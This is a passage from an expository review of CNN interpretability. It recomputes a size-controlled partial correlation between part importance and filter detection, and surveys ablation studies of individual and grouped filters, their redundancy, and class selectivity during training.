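Part size complicates the conclusion because it correlates with both measures, at 0.7 with AP and 0.87 with the drop in class score. Blacking out a torso removes far more of the animal than blacking out an ear, so it should lower the score more even if every square centimetre of the animal were equally informative. The box test also favours large parts, for different reasons. Because both measures rise with size, they will correlate with each other even if a part's importance has no influence on whether the filters detect it.

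A partial correlation shows how much of the relationship remains when size is held fixed. In effect, it predicts each part's importance and AP from its size, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With $D$ for the drop in class score, $A$ for AP and $S$ for size,

$$r_{DA \cdot S} = \frac{r_{DA} - r_{DS}\, r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DS}^2)(1 - r_{AS}^2)}} = \frac{0.65 - 0.87 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.87^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}} = \frac{0.041}{0.352} \approx 0.12$$

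Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues do not report this value, which is calculated from their three published correlations. If size were the only link between importance and AP, the expected correlation would be 0.87 × 0.7 = 0.61, and the observed 0.65 is only slightly higher.

The result is sensitive to rounding, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers and the paper gives the correlation between size and AP to only one decimal place. The unrounded correlation could be anywhere from 0.65, which would make the partial correlation 0.23, to 0.75, which would make it about zero. Rounding in the other two correlations widens the range for the partial correlation slightly, to between −0.04 and 0.24. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since with 105 parts a partial correlation of 0.12 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.30, even if we generously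 assume that parts of the same object are independent.

The claim is true as a description, since the parts that matter more for recognition do have a higher AP. But the correlations give almost no support to the idea that filters come to detect a part because it is useful for recognition, since size explains nearly all of the relationship.

They don't refute the idea either. Size accounts for about three quarters of the variation in importance (0.87² = 0.76), so a test that holds size fixed has little variation left to explain. Size might also be part of the explanation. If a network learns to detect torsos because large parts provide more evidence, holding size fixed removes the effect being tested. Bicycle wheels and people's heads still support the original claim, since both are fairly small for their AP. A better test would compare parts of similar size, or divide each drop in score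 by the area blacked out.

### The dispute over single units

In 2018, researchers began to dispute whether individual filters matter at all. Morcos and colleagues asked whether filters that respond to one class are more important than those with no obvious preference. They measured class selectivity with the same formula as CCMAS, which Gale and colleagues later criticised, taking class $A$ to be the one with the highest mean response. They then switched off one unit at a time and recorded the change in the loss, a measure of error, over the whole test set.

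*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) concludes that selective units such as "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than other units but no more important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to be less important. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than the rest.

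The weakness of CCMAS is unlikely to explain this, since the results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the outcome depends on what one measures. They switched off single filters in AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks and recorded accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a layer 5 filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in layer 5, removing the filter lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

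The two findings are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test images. A 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. In a hypothetical example, removing one filter lowers accuracy on a single class by 36.5 points, and removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points in the first case and by 0.2 in the second, so the second filter appears twice as important even though no class noticeably depends on it.

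Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective filters reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A filter's overlap with the concepts in Network Dissection also predicted the loss in the worst-affected class, though less strongly. Some loss in the worst of 365 classes will occur by chance, so the researchers repeated the ablations with random combinations of filters. These losses were smaller, which indicates that individual filters carry class-specific information.

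They also tested whether the class that depends on a filter can be predicted from the concepts the filter matches. They trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from the filter's overlap with every Network Dissection concept. On filters from two networks that it had not been trained on, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 in 39 per cent of cases.

In one example, they took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and removed a filter that responds to wheels. The three classes that lost the most accuracy were all objects for which wheels are important.

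The ablation score of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measures each class separately, so their results don't conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues. Differences between the networks may also contribute to the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and both groups found that it spreads class information more evenly over the filters. But batch normalisation can't be the main reason, because overall accuracy didn't reflect the importance of selective filters even in an AlexNet without it.

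Class selectivity also does not reliably identify part detectors. A filter that detects wheels responds to several classes, so Morcos and colleagues would count it among the less selective units. They acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

### Small groups of filters

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach to groups of filters in their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by their importance for one class on training images, then measured how removing groups of them changed accuracy at telling that class from all others on held-out images. The test was balanced, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

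| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not stated |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results are similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduces average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowers it by only 3.6 points.

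Removing the other 492 filters, as in the last row of the table, also removes most of the evidence for rival classes, which makes it easier for "ski resort" to keep a high score. That row therefore doesn't show that those filters contribute nothing to recognising ski resorts. The first three rows don't have this problem. Zhou and colleagues had found much the same in AlexNet, where removing the ten most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, while removing randomly chosen filters had a negligible effect.

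Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that best match a concept tend to be important for many classes, while filters important for one class or none match concepts less well. We would expect this pattern if several objects shared part detectors. But most of the labels in that layer are for whole objects, and the study doesn't report the effect of removing part filters separately.

Their clearest causal result for something like a part comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. They took the 20 filters that best matched doors and forced them to respond strongly at a chosen position. The network readily replaced a window with a door in a size and style that suited the building, but it almost never generated a door in a tree or in the sky. In a generator, filters that match a part can therefore cause the part to appear, although later layers determine whether it fits.

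### Redundant filters, and filters the network could do without

Ablation can miss a filter's role when another filter does the same job. If two filters respond to the same wheels, removing one may have no effect, while removing both may ruin the network's recognition of the class. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) also describes the opposite case, in which two units carry no information about the class separately but determine it together. For example, the class might be "car" when exactly one of the two is active. Neither unit's response alone would then predict the class, so any measure of individual selectivity would rate both as useless.

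In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) proposed that selective filters are dispensable because other filters can replace them. For each filter, they generated an image that activates it strongly and counted how many other filters in the layer responded more strongly to that image. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, selective filters had more of these substitutes. This relationship was absent in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, so substitution can't be a general explanation.

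Even a perfect ablation test would show only that a trained network depends on a filter, not that it had to learn such a filter to perform well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by penalizing class selectivity during training. Lowering selectivity made a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet over 2 percentage points more accurate. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of 2 points. Weighted combinations of filters also became less selective, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved there.

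Such filters may form because the network needs them early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet and found that removing class-selective units from the early and intermediate layers did much more harm in the first epochs (passes through the training set) than at the end. Penalising selectivity only after this period had a negligible effect. The paper describes these units in the finished network as a vestige of a phase when they were necessary.

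More recent work selects units by their contribution to the output instead of their responses. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares the two approaches in a vision transformer. Removing groups of units chosen by contribution did damage that was more specific to the intended class, especially in later layers. In the deeper half of the network, removing groups chosen by response hurt other classes more than the intended one. A strong response to a class is therefore an unreliable sign that the class depends on the unit, and there is no obvious reason why a strong response to a part should be more reliable.
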